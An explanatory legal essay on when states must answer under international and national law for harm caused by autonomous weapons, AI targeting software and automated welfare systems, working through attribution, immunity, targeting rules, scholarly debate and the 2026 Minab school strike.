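# Who answers when a state's autonomous system harms people, at home or abroad

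## What must be true before a state pays for harm its machine caused?

State liability for autonomous systems is the law on when a government must answer for harm caused by machines and software working on its behalf. Governments use such systems to shoot down missiles, propose targets for air strikes, flag suspects and stop welfare payments. Some of these systems injure or ruin people who did nothing wrong. No single code covers these cases. The rules, most of which are older than the technology, come partly from international law, which binds states, and partly from the national law of whichever country's courts the injured person turns to.

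States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than ten years but have not concluded one. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, ended a review conference without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The convention works by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from powers including the United States and Russia was enough to block the mandate. A group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. For now, people injured by autonomous weapons must rely on general law.

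### Three kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the weapon's sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape or a radar signal, and that the weapon applies force when the readings match a general "target profile". The person who activates it therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, exactly what it will hit or when.

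One example of an autonomous weapon is the close-in weapon system, a rapid-firing gun that many warships carry to destroy incoming missiles. Such weapons do not need artificial intelligence. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems generally run on simple rules. Even a landmine fits the ICRC's definition, because the victim's footstep sets it off.

Governments have not agreed on which weapons count as autonomous. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems offers only provisional wording, under which the weapon must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. US policy classifies weapons by the role of the human operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that the Pentagon's directive puts weapons whose operator can watch and halt an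 attack into a separate "human-supervised" class, and that the directive does not apply to mines at all. The International Committee of the Red Cross counts both as autonomous weapons. This disagreement matters a good deal for a future ban but less for compensation, because the general rules on when a state must pay do not depend on whether a weapon is classed as autonomous.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets, suspects or claims for a human who formally decides. Israel has used AI-generated targets in Gaza. *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a commentary by Gerald Mako for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, cites reports that operators approved such targets in an average of 20 seconds, with an error rate of 10%. These figures are second-hand and do not come from a court's findings. If they are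 roughly right, the human check was cursory. Still, an investigator can question the person who approved a particular target, whereas nobody approves the particular victim of a landmine.

An automated administrative system applies rules to official records and issues or prepares a decision about someone's money, status or rights. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, caused large-scale harm with crude software. It averaged a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records across the fortnights of the year and raised a debt where the result did not match what the person had reported. Anyone with irregular earnings could therefore appear to owe money. Hundreds of thousands of people received demands, and in 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no lawful basis for a debt it had calculated this way.

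Few decided cases concern a fully autonomous weapon. Much of the law that would apply to one comes from disputes over ordinary weapons or over software that advised an official.

### Crime, tort and international wrong

Asking whether a strike or a decision was "illegal" raises at least three questions, with different defendants and consequences, though people often treat them as one.

A crime is a wrong for which a court punishes a person, and a conviction need not bring the victim any money. Only serious violations of the law of armed conflict are war crimes, and the state of mind of the accused matters. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) identify two fairly clear cases, in which someone uses the weapon either intending to attack protected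 people or objects, or knowing that it will cause civilian harm out of proportion to the expected military advantage. Whether recklessness is enough is disputed. This matters because an operator who trusts an unreliable machine will more often be reckless than malicious.

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award money. *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* (Contino and Kuersten, 2023) uses the common example of a careless driver who must pay the victim of a crash. Tort law is meant to compensate injured people and deter carelessness. It also ordinarily makes employers liable for what employees do in their jobs, so a claim about one official's carelessness can become a claim against the employer. Special rules apply when the employer is a state.

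A state commits an international wrong when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches a duty it owes under international law. This test comes from Article 2 of *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the standard account by the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of legal experts. These ILC Articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as reflecting customary law that binds every state.

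As Bo and colleagues point out, that definition makes neither fault nor damage a general requirement; each matters only if the particular obligation requires it. For instance, a state that has joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons for legality. If it skips the review, it has broken the protocol even if the weapon has not hurt anybody. The state also can't rely on approval under its own law, because under Article 3 international law alone determines whether the act was wrongful.

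The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) advises against calling a state's breach of an international obligation a "tort", because that word may have a special meaning in national law. The advice is sound, since proving negligence in a national court does not prove that the state broke a treaty, and a state can break a treaty without being liable in tort to anyone.

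A state's responsibility for a wrong is likewise separate from any individual's criminal guilt. The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, held in 2007 that a state can in principle be responsible for genocide even if no court has convicted an individual of it.

A single event can nevertheless be all three. If an officer sends an autonomous weapon into a village knowing that only civilians live there, and it kills some of them, the officer has committed a war crime, the state has breached the law of armed conflict, and the killings are torts under the ordinary law of most countries. Suppose instead that soldiers attack a real military target after every feasible check, expecting little harm to civilians, and a fragment blinds a passer-by. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilians and attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, but it does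 not forbid all civilian harm. So despite the passer-by's injury, there is probably no crime, no international wrong and, if the soldiers took reasonable care, no negligence.

Other events are only one of the three. For example, an army driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian in the driver's own country has usually committed a tort but nothing that concerns another state.

### Four conditions for a successful claim

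For an injured person to receive money as of right, four things generally have to be true at once:

1. The conduct counts as the state's.
2. The conduct broke a rule.
3. Some forum may hear the claim.
4. Someone has a duty to pay.

All four conditions must hold before a state pays, and much confusion about "accountability gaps" comes from mistaking a failure of one condition for a failure of another.

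Lawyers call the first step attribution. A state acts through people, so the law has to determine whose conduct counts as the state's. Under the ILC Articles, the conduct of a state's own organs always counts, from ministries and the armed forces down to local offices. But Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, thinks it is difficult to attribute an autonomous system's unpredictable behaviour to a state when no human specifically directed it. Bo and colleagues treat it as uncontested that state responsibility applies to these weapons, and see the difficulty in how it applies. Much depends on whether one looks for a human behind the final shot or behind the decision to field the weapon.

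The claimant must show a breach as well as harm. That means naming a rule, such as a treaty provision or a duty of care, and showing that the conduct fell short of it. This can be hard to prove with complex software. Mako notes that evidence can be nearly impossible to obtain when the system's design and training data are classified. Bo and colleagues agree that opaque software complicates an investigation, but add that digital logs might make it easier to trace a decision back to a person than it is with older weapons. Which effect is stronger will depend on whether the state keeps the logs and whether anyone can make it hand them over.

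A state sometimes owes compensation even for lawful conduct, as when it takes private property for a public purpose. The International Law Commission treats payment in such cases as a separate duty, so the state commits a wrong only if it fails to pay. Present law requires proof of a breach before a state must pay for harm from its autonomous systems, but a legislature or treaty could change that by creating a similar duty to pay.

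There must also be a forum with the power to hear the claim. A state becomes responsible under international law as soon as it commits the wrong, so it can owe reparation even when no court will hear the victim. At the international level, the claim may also belong to the victim's state, which can choose not to pursue it. In national courts, the usual obstacle is immunity.

Last, somebody must have a duty to pay. Under the ILC Articles, a responsible state owes full reparation, which can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or giving "satisfaction" such as a formal apology. In the United States, Contino and Kuersten explain, federal employees are generally shielded from personal liability for torts they commit at work, and many could not pay a large award anyway. The government can, and Congress has set up a standing source of money, the Judgment Fund, for successful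 claims under the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA), the 1946 statute that permits many suits against the government for such torts. Federal law also limits the damages. A state may also choose to give a victim money without admitting liability, but the victim cannot insist on this "ex gratia" payment because the state has no duty to make it.

### The two immunities

Sovereign immunity protects a state from suit in its own courts unless it has consented, and foreign state immunity protects it from suit in the courts of another state. Where either applies, the forum condition is not met because the court cannot hear the claim. Neither immunity makes the conduct lawful, and under Article 32 of the ILC Articles a state cannot use its own domestic law to justify failing in its international duties.

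A state's immunity in its own courts can be broad. Before 1946, a person injured by a federal employee in the United States generally could not sue the government for the tort. The practical option was to ask Congress for a private bill, a statute compensating that one person. These bills took up Congress's time, and critics thought the practice unjust. The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) replaced much of it with a general consent to be sued, with exceptions that include some for policy choices and combat.

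Foreign state immunity rests mainly on the equality of states. If no state ranks above another, none should have to submit its official acts to another's judges. States also have practical reasons to grant immunity. A government that lets its courts try foreign armies can expect foreign courts to try its own, and judges who rule on another state's conduct may disrupt diplomacy, which is the executive's job. A state's consent to be sued in its own courts therefore does not allow a victim to sue it in another country's courts.

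Equality between states is irrelevant when a state is sued in its own courts, so defenders of immunity there rely on other reasons. One is the separation of powers. Legislatures decide how to spend public money and executives decide policy, and a damages suit can draw a judge into both. Another is the protection of public funds. Contino and Kuersten put payments under the FTCA at about $525 million in the 2022 fiscal year, less than a hundredth of one percent of the more than $6 trillion the federal government spent. But the statute already excludes whole classes of claim, so the figure does not show what a year of war would cost if those claims were allowed.

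The remaining reason for immunity is that officials who fear lawsuits may choose whatever limits the government's exposure over whatever serves the public. The worry is greater for soldiers, because a commander under fire who stops to think about damages may hesitate when delay is deadly. This argument seems strong for decisions made in battle, but it is weaker for autonomous weapons because, as Bo and colleagues describe, people set the parameters for finding and attacking targets in advance, from the design stage up to activation. They make some of those choices at a desk, with time to test and take advice. Immunity's defenders can reply that choosing a weapon is itself a military judgment, and one that courts are poorly placed to review.

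### One drone, four injured people

Suppose a state operates an armed patrol drone that selects and fires on targets by itself. Because of a software fault, it mistakes a harmless person for a target on four occasions. It injures a resident near a test range at home, one of the state's own soldiers, a civilian in a foreign war zone and, in peacetime, a fisherman on the high seas. Although the fault and the wound are the same each time, the four people are in different legal positions.

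## Is the machine's act an act of the state?

A crew launched the patrol drone, its software misread the sensor data, and it shot the fisherman without anyone ordering it to. Before his government can claim anything from the state operating the drone, the shot has to count as that state's conduct. Most writers on the subject think it does, but they disagree about why, and the reason affects what a claimant has to prove.

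The ILC Articles contain no rule for machines. Article 2 requires both attribution and breach. In its commentary on that article, the International Law Commission explains that a state cannot act by itself, so a person or group must have done something or failed to do it. A lawyer for the fisherman would therefore look at the conduct of the drone's crew, the commander who approved the patrol, and the officials who tested and bought the system.

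A state can be responsible for failing to act. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, that there were mines in its waters and did not warn other states. The Court did not need to establish who had laid the mines. Although the case did not involve software, a mine also goes off without anyone deciding to fire it.

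### The rules, applied to a weapon that goes wrong

Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, always counts as the state's. This applies to a junior technician as much as to a general. Gaeta (2024) argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that if soldiers launch the drone, the attack is the state's whatever weapon they chose, even if it is an "unintended engagement", the military term for a strike on something the operator did not mean to hit.

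Under Article 5, a private body's conduct counts as the state's if national law has given that body public powers and it was using them at the time. The Commission's example is a security firm whose staff act as prison guards. If such a firm ran an armed sentry system at a prison and the system shot an inmate by mistake, the shooting would probably be the state's act. The firm's sale of sentry systems to other customers would not count as an act of the state. The claimant does not have to show that any official controlled the firm's decision, which helps when the firm left the decision to software.

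Article 7 covers people who exceed their authority or disobey orders. In the leading case, Caire, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the men had acted under cover of their status as officers and used means that status gave them. So if an operator sends the drone outside its approved area, the state cannot use its own orders as a defence. Article 7 may not cover a drone that exceeds its programming, because the article applies to organs, persons and entities with public authority, and a drone is not obviously any of these. It also doesn't need to cover the drone if the launch was already the state's act.

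Article 8 covers private people who in fact act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, such as unofficial "volunteers" who fly drones for an army. Any one of these is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that caused the harm. The Commission excludes conduct that was only peripheral to an operation and escaped the state's control.

Under Article 11 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), conduct that no other rule attributes to a state still becomes its act if the state "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". In 1980 the ICJ ruled that the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran had become Iran's act once Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to prolong it. A government that claimed credit for a private group's drone strike could likewise make the strike its own act. Expressing regret or making an ex gratia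 payment does not seem to be enough. Article 11 adds little where the state's own forces launched the weapon.

### Tool or agent?

Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, treats the machine as a tool and argues that some human act or omission must have helped to cause the violation. Whose conduct counts depends on the technology. If an operator uses image recognition as an aid while also looking at the scene directly, the operator's conduct is enough. The operator of an air-defence system on automatic may have a moment to abort but knows little about what is happening, so Boutin looks instead to those who decided to deploy the system and set its limits. When software recommends targets faster than anyone can check them, the relevant conduct may be the operator's or that of the officials who adopted the software, depending on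 how much control the operator really had.

Boutin sees real difficulty only with a speculative future machine, perhaps sentient, that evolves beyond human control, because its link to any person could be too weak. Lawyers might then treat the machine as an agent acting under the state's direction or control within Article 8, though she dislikes the implication that machines are independent agents. But a machine that had slipped out of control could easily fall outside Article 8, and, as Gaeta points out, Article 7 does not extend to those whose conduct is attributed to the state only through Article 8.

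Gaeta thinks it is a mistake to look for a cause, because attribution is a legal rule about whose conduct counts as the state's. Roberto Ago, the rapporteur whose work was the basis for the Commission's attribution rules, wrote that attribution had "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". For Gaeta, it is enough that people acting for the state launched an attack. If a faulty shell lands on a school, nobody doubts that the gunners fired it. Gaeta adds that if Boutin accepts the decision to deploy as a close enough cause when the weapon is an air-defence system, it is hard to see why it should not be when the weapon is more sophisticated.

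Gaeta seems to have a better reading of the ILC Articles than Boutin, but they reach the same result for a weapon that an army could field today. Gaeta takes Boutin's problem case to be any intelligent weapon that works without the possibility of human intervention, whereas Boutin confines it to machines that do not exist and concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states. When soldiers launch the weapon, Article 4 does not require anyone to have directed the final shot, which also answers Gerald Mako's doubt about attributing behaviour that no human specifically directed.

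Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, also finds the commander's conduct sufficient under present law. But she distinguishes existing weapons, which match what they detect against categories people have defined, from possible future weapons that could change their own operating rules beyond set limits. She proposes that the law treat such a future weapon as an "agent" of the state, with much the same status as a state organ.

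Her reason is fairness to the commander. As long as the state's responsibility depends on the commander's wrongful conduct, the commander may face disciplinary or criminal charges, even if the weapon had passed its legal review, the commander used it in conditions like those of its tests, and it went wrong anyway. She borrows the idea of an agent from a 1949 ICJ opinion about the United Nations, which defined an agent, in short, as "any person through whom it acts". The Court had humans in mind, and a weapon is not a person in any ordinary sense. Pacholska acknowledges this. She offers a proposal for what the law might become, says that nobody has used it in practice, and denies that it would give machines legal or moral standing of their own.

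Jaemin Lee, a legal scholar, doubts that the existing rules settle the matter. Rohit Gupta's *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) quotes Lee as writing that state responsibility will depend on "the final conclusion of this question of the nature of AI". In Gupta's summary, Lee argues that AI systems may become independent enough to call for legal personhood, and that it would then be problematic to hold owners responsible for acts they neither knew of nor controlled. Lee also suggests that a system to which a state delegates authority might count as one of the state's organs or entities.

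Gupta replies that "organ" and "entity" in the ILC Articles ultimately refer to human beings, so present law gives no basis for that suggestion. Nor does it need one, because people deploy and use every existing system. If a future machine did break the link between people and its acts, Gupta would fall back on the state's own duties to protect human rights and to prevent harm to other states from activities under its control. These duties are a weaker basis for a claim because they require only due diligence, roughly a reasonable effort. A state could plead that it did its best and that nobody could have foreseen what the software would do. Gupta also accepts that Lee's question may one day become a real one.

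A state that passed a law making a military AI system a legal person would presumably still be responsible for what the system does. According to the International Law Commission, a state cannot avoid responsibility for a body that in fact acts as its organ by denying it that status in national law, or by dividing itself into separate legal persons.

### What the choice changes

Pacholska gives the example of an army base near a front line whose automatic gun can fire on people. After dark, villagers fleeing an attack approach through the fields. They carry machetes for protection and do not heed the warnings. In one version, the gun fires without human confirmation.

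On Gaeta's approach, the state has attacked civilians, and the remaining question is whether the attack broke the law. On Pacholska's reading of present law, the wrongful conduct was the commander's decision to use this kind of gun. If the gun were an agent of the state, a court could compare the gun's performance with what the law requires.

These approaches require different evidence. To challenge the decision to deploy, the villagers' lawyers would want test results, the weapon review and the commander's orders, all of which the army holds. If the shooting itself is the relevant conduct, a recording and the identity of the dead may be most of what they need. However, some states read an element of intent into the ban on attacking civilians, which makes honest mistakes matter, and under the agent theory it is unclear what would count as an honest mistake by a gun.

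Focusing on earlier decisions can also help claimants. Boutin points out that developing or buying a system is itself an act of the state. A government that keeps developing a weapon after learning that the weapon cannot comply with the law may therefore commit a wrong before anyone fires it.

### Malfunction, hijacking and deception

On 25 February 1991, a software fault stopped a US Patriot missile-defence system at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from tracking an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. Because the victims were American, the case did not test the law between states. Had they been foreigners, the Patriot would still have been a US system run by US forces, despite the fault.

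A malfunction matters more as an excuse. Article 23 allows for *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation. The excuse fails if the state's own conduct brought the situation about or if the state had assumed the risk. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually accept it for a simple mechanical malfunction but treat design failures differently, while Gaeta doubts that a state could easily meet the conditions after an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target. Misidentifying a fisherman is indeed different from a cable snapping, because the state chose the software and, if it knew that the software could behave unpredictably, arguably took the risk. Even if the plea succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether the state must compensate for material loss.

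Suppose instead that an enemy takes over the drone. The ILC Articles have no special rule for hijacked machines, but their general rules give a fairly clear answer. If the enemy's military hackers steer the drone into a village, Article 4 makes the attack their state's act. The attack is not the owner's act, because nobody acting for the owner launched it. If the hackers are private criminals, the attack may not be any state's act.

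The owner can still be responsible for its own omissions. The Commission gives the example of an embassy seized by private individuals. The host state is not responsible for the seizure as such, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. By analogy, an army that left a control link unprotected, or made no effort to recover the drone, might be responsible for that failure, provided it had a duty to prevent the harm.

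An enemy could deceive the drone without taking control of it. Boutin mentions that slight changes to an image can make recognition software misclassify it. If an enemy used this trick to make the drone fire on a bus, the attack would still be the owner state's act, because that state's forces launched it. The deception would be relevant to whether they had broken any rule. People on the ground can rarely tell a hijacked drone from a deceived one, so if a government falsely blamed hackers, it might be difficult to refute the claim without the government's logs.

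### Helping someone else to strike

A state that gives autonomous weapons to an armed group abroad is not automatically responsible for what the group does with them. International courts have used two different tests for when a group's acts count as the state's, in cases that did not concern automated weapons. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, a rebel force. But it said the contras' violations would be US acts only if the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place, and that heavy subsidies were not enough. In Tadić (1999), the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal accepted "overall control", which requires the state to help plan and supervise the group's operations as well as fund and equip it.

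Zigane (2026), in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, prefers the Tadić test for AI weapons because opaque software and weaker chains of command make it extremely hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation. This is a good practical argument, but it conflicts with the ICJ's case law. The Court kept the effective control test in its 2007 genocide judgment, and the International Law Commission notes that Tadić concerned an individual's criminal responsibility. A claim based only on a state's supply of weapons would therefore probably fail.

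The technology might sometimes provide the missing evidence of control. If the supplying state's staff load the target profiles for each mission, they are taking part in the operation. A remote off-switch that nobody uses seems weaker evidence, because the test requires control over the operation and not only a power to interrupt it.

In a coalition, each state normally answers for its own forces. Article 6 shifts responsibility to a state that borrows another state's organ, but only if the organ acts under the borrower's authority and exclusive direction and control. Most coalition troops stay under their own government. If a unit acts on the joint instructions of two states, its conduct can be attributed to both.

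A shared target list is harder. Boutin imagines a state that passes on AI-generated targets which still need checking, and a partner that strikes them without adequate human approval. The strike is the partner's act. The state that supplied the list may nevertheless be responsible under Article 16, which covers a state that aids another's wrongful act while knowing the circumstances, if the act would also be wrongful had the helper committed it. Its responsibility is for the help, not for the strike. For Boutin it arises once the supplier becomes aware of what the partner is doing, for instance because mistakes keep recurring. (German courts have dealt with a related question about the US air base at Ramstein.)

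How much the helper must know or want is disputed. The text of Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but under the Commission's commentary it also matters whether the helper "intended to facilitate" the wrong. The difference matters for Zigane's main example, US aid to Israel, whose use of AI in Gaza has included decision-support software. Zigane argues that the conditions of Article 16 seem to be met, because UN and other official reports had described Israeli violations and because the aid is meant to facilitate Israel's military operations. This is a scholar's conclusion, not a court's. It can also be challenged, because a government can intend to help its ally's military operations without intending to help it break the law. Zigane's argument is considerably stronger if knowledge is enough.

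States that supply weapons or targeting help also have a duty under Common Article 1 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for the conventions. On Boutin's reading, a state can break this duty if it should have known of its partner's violations, so it could not protect itself by declining to check the partner's error rate.

### Whose responsibility gap?

The phrase "responsibility gap" goes back to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias about machines that learn by interacting with their surroundings. Because of this learning, makers and users cannot fully predict the machines' mistakes, and it seems wrong to blame people for them. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic applied the idea to weapons in *Mind the Gap* (2015). The debate that followed centred on punishing individuals. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, gives the example of an autonomous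 weapon that sinks a cruise ship or brings down a passenger jet although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof argues that existing international law makes no one criminally liable in such a case.

According to Gaeta, the person who uses the weapon performs the physical part of the crime by directing or launching an attack, but may lack the guilty mind. The size of this gap in responsibility depends on the court. The Yugoslavia tribunal seems to have accepted recklessness about whether the people under attack were civilians, whereas the International Criminal Court's rules generally require intent and knowledge. A commander who keeps using a weapon after it has hit the wrong people may have the necessary intent. Programmers are harder to prosecute because they usually work in peacetime, and a war crime must be connected with an armed conflict. Marta Bo argues, however, that they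 keep significant control through the weapon's design.

A state can still be responsible, because the law of state responsibility does not generally require a guilty mind. *Mind the Gap* itself, as quoted by Pacholska, accepted that responsibility for unlawful acts by these weapons "could be assigned relatively easily to the user state". A few scholars disagree. Pacholska cites a 2016 article by Jean-Gabriel Castel and Matthew Castel for the view that a fully autonomous machine's conduct is not the state's unless the state had direct and effective control over it. Their view seems to apply to soldiers a test that Article 8 reserves for private people.

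Governments have sided with the majority. In 2022 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons stressed that every internationally wrongful act of a state involving such weapons "entails international responsibility of that state". The claimant must still show that the act was wrongful, which is often the harder part after a mistaken strike.

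## When does a mistaken strike break international law?

Whether a mistaken strike breaks international law depends on which rule the claimant invokes, because only some rules require fault. A state commits genocide, for example, only if people acting for it intend to destroy a group. But a state that promises to repay a loan on 1 March and pays on 2 March has broken its promise, even if the delay was a clerk's innocent mistake.

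The relevant obligations to civilians in a war zone come from international humanitarian law, much of which is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, treats the protocol's main targeting provisions as customary law, which also binds the United States.

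### What the rules on attack require

The rule of distinction allows attacks only against combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Its past use is therefore irrelevant, and a former barracks that is now a school must be treated as a school. If there is doubt about a building normally used for civilian purposes, the attacker must presume that it is civilian. On its face, the rule of distinction is broken whenever the target is not actually military, even if the attacker believed it was.

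A related rule prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using weapons that cannot be aimed at one.

The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. In its 2003 judgment in Galić, a case about the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. An attacker who reasonably expects a building to be empty has not broken this rule if it turns out to be full. Just Security points out that an officer who took the Minab school for an unoccupied military facility could have estimated a low civilian risk and approved the strike. That estimate would have been sound given the officer's mistaken belief about the building.

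The duty to take precautions is a duty of care. Those who plan an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians as far as feasible, and cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. An attacker who did everything feasible and still hit the wrong target has complied with this duty. Checking nothing breaches it, even if the strike happens to hit a military target.

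A claimant can win a case over a mistaken strike without proving intent, as a 2004 ruling against Eritrea shows. In June 1998, Eritrean aircraft sent to attack the airport at Mekele, in Ethiopia, dropped cluster bombs on a neighbourhood with a school, killing dozens of civilians. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an international tribunal the two states had set up after their war, did not find that Eritrea had meant to hit civilians, but held it liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. People flew the aircraft, so the case did not concern autonomy.

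The duty to review new weapons applies much earlier. Under Article 36 of the protocol, a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state need not publish its answer. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers software that only proposes targets. It probably should when an army relies on the software to decide what to attack, since the software is then part of its method of warfare. An update that changes how a system recognises targets also seems to need a new review.

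A state that properly reviews an autonomous system should learn roughly how often the system makes mistakes. This also helps later claimants, because the state cannot then easily plead that a mistake was unforeseeable.

### The careful attacker who is wrong

Suppose the patrol drone's operators test it thoroughly and take every feasible precaution, but it still kills a farmer in the foreign war zone because it mistakes his shovel for a rifle. The state has met its duty of precaution, but lawyers disagree about whether it has broken the rule of distinction.

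Some say that a mistaken strike on a civilian does break international law. Just Security describes the obligation as objective, so a strike directed at something that was in fact civilian is, on its face, a violation. On this reading, the attacker's sincere belief affects only how much blame the attacker deserves. This fits easily with the absence of a general fault requirement in international law. It also places the loss on the side that chose to fire, which seems fairer than leaving it with the victim's family.

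Others reply that the law forbids *directing* attacks at civilians, and that soldiers who aim at someone they reasonably take for a rifleman are not doing that. They add that limiting the duty to verify targets to what is feasible would have little point if every error were a breach. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders have to make decisions based on the information reasonably available to them at the time. According to Just Security, US doctrine similarly accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful.

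Supporters of this second reading often cite the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. A US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge, holding that he had to be judged on the situation as it appeared to him. But that was a criminal trial of one man, so it is weak authority on what a state owes.

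The argument about verification is weaker than it looks, because the duty to verify serves a purpose under either reading. It also covers an attacker who carelessly fails to check a target that turns out to be lawful. The argument from the word "directing" is better, and the practice of several military powers supports it. No international court appears to have directly decided the question for a state that had taken every feasible precaution, so it remains open.

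Even if a reasonable mistake is an excuse, the mistake may have to be reasonable for the state as a whole, not only for the last person involved. In McCann v United Kingdom (1995), British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot three members of the Irish Republican Army, believing they were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three had no detonator. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed what they had been told, but it found by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life. One reason was that the authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

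The court in McCann applied human rights law, which is stricter than the law of armed conflict and would be the natural basis for a claim by the fisherman shot in peacetime. Its reasoning suits automated systems well, because the officials who decided what would appear on the screen may be at fault even when the operator who trusted it is blameless.

### A system with a known error rate

In this invented example, an army uses software that proposes 1,000 buildings as military targets. Tests have shown that 2% of its proposals are wrong. The army strikes all 1,000, so it should expect to hit about 20 civilian buildings. If the errors are independent, the chance that it hits none is about one in 600 million.

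If distinction is an obligation of result, the state has committed about 20 breaches and owes reparation for all of them, however good its testing was. Before the war, it could have estimated roughly how much it would owe.

If a reasonable mistake is an excuse, the number of unlawful strikes could be anywhere from zero to 20. The software was 98% likely to be right about any one building, and a commander who relied on odds like that would often seem reasonable. But a commander who approves the whole list knows that it contains about 20 mistakes, without knowing which buildings they are. No treaty sets an acceptable error rate, so a court would probably have to ask what else the army could have done.

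Suppose an analyst could catch three out of four mistakes by spending 15 minutes comparing each building with a recent satellite image. The expected number of wrong strikes would fall from 20 to five. Checking the whole list would take 25 analysts ten hours. If the targets are fixed buildings, that delay looks feasible in most wars. An army that skipped the check would have breached its duty of precaution, and could hardly defend the 15 avoidable strikes as reasonable mistakes. If the targets are rocket launchers that move every hour, the check may be impossible, and on this reading all 20 strikes might be lawful.

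The proportionality rule would do little to restrain this army. Officers estimate how many bystanders are near a target they assume is real, so they can easily leave out the chance that the target itself is a mistake. Even if they included it, a 2% chance of killing five people in a house adds 0.1 expected deaths to each strike, too few to rule out most attacks on military targets.

Real errors are rarely independent. Errors from an old database, for example, cluster in buildings that have changed use since its last update, and an army that knows this can look for them there. Press reports suggest that the strike on Minab was an error of this kind.

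### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The base was a lawful target. Staff had begun sending the children home because the war had started. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents after the first impact, and the second missile hit that room. Accounts differ on whether there was a third. Munitions experts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have used in the war.

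The reported death tolls differ, though less than they did at first. Iranian authorities initially reported 168 dead. In April the Minab prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, lowered the figure to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month fetus. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths from military action, has identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children, and gives 168 as its upper figure. Airwars does not accept a government's list without independent sources for the names, so its similar count makes the prosecutor's total somewhat more credible. Just Security puts the number at 165 or more, and US Congress member Sara Jacobs has cited 175. These differences would affect compensation but have almost no effect on whether the strike was lawful.

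The school building had once belonged to the base. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security, a fence went up around it, the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the military site. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had reportedly used the agency's outdated data to create the target coordinates.

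The Decoder, a technology news site citing a *Los Angeles Times* report, reports that a US government analyst flagged the change in 2019 in a note that went unseen because US intelligence systems did not share data with each other.

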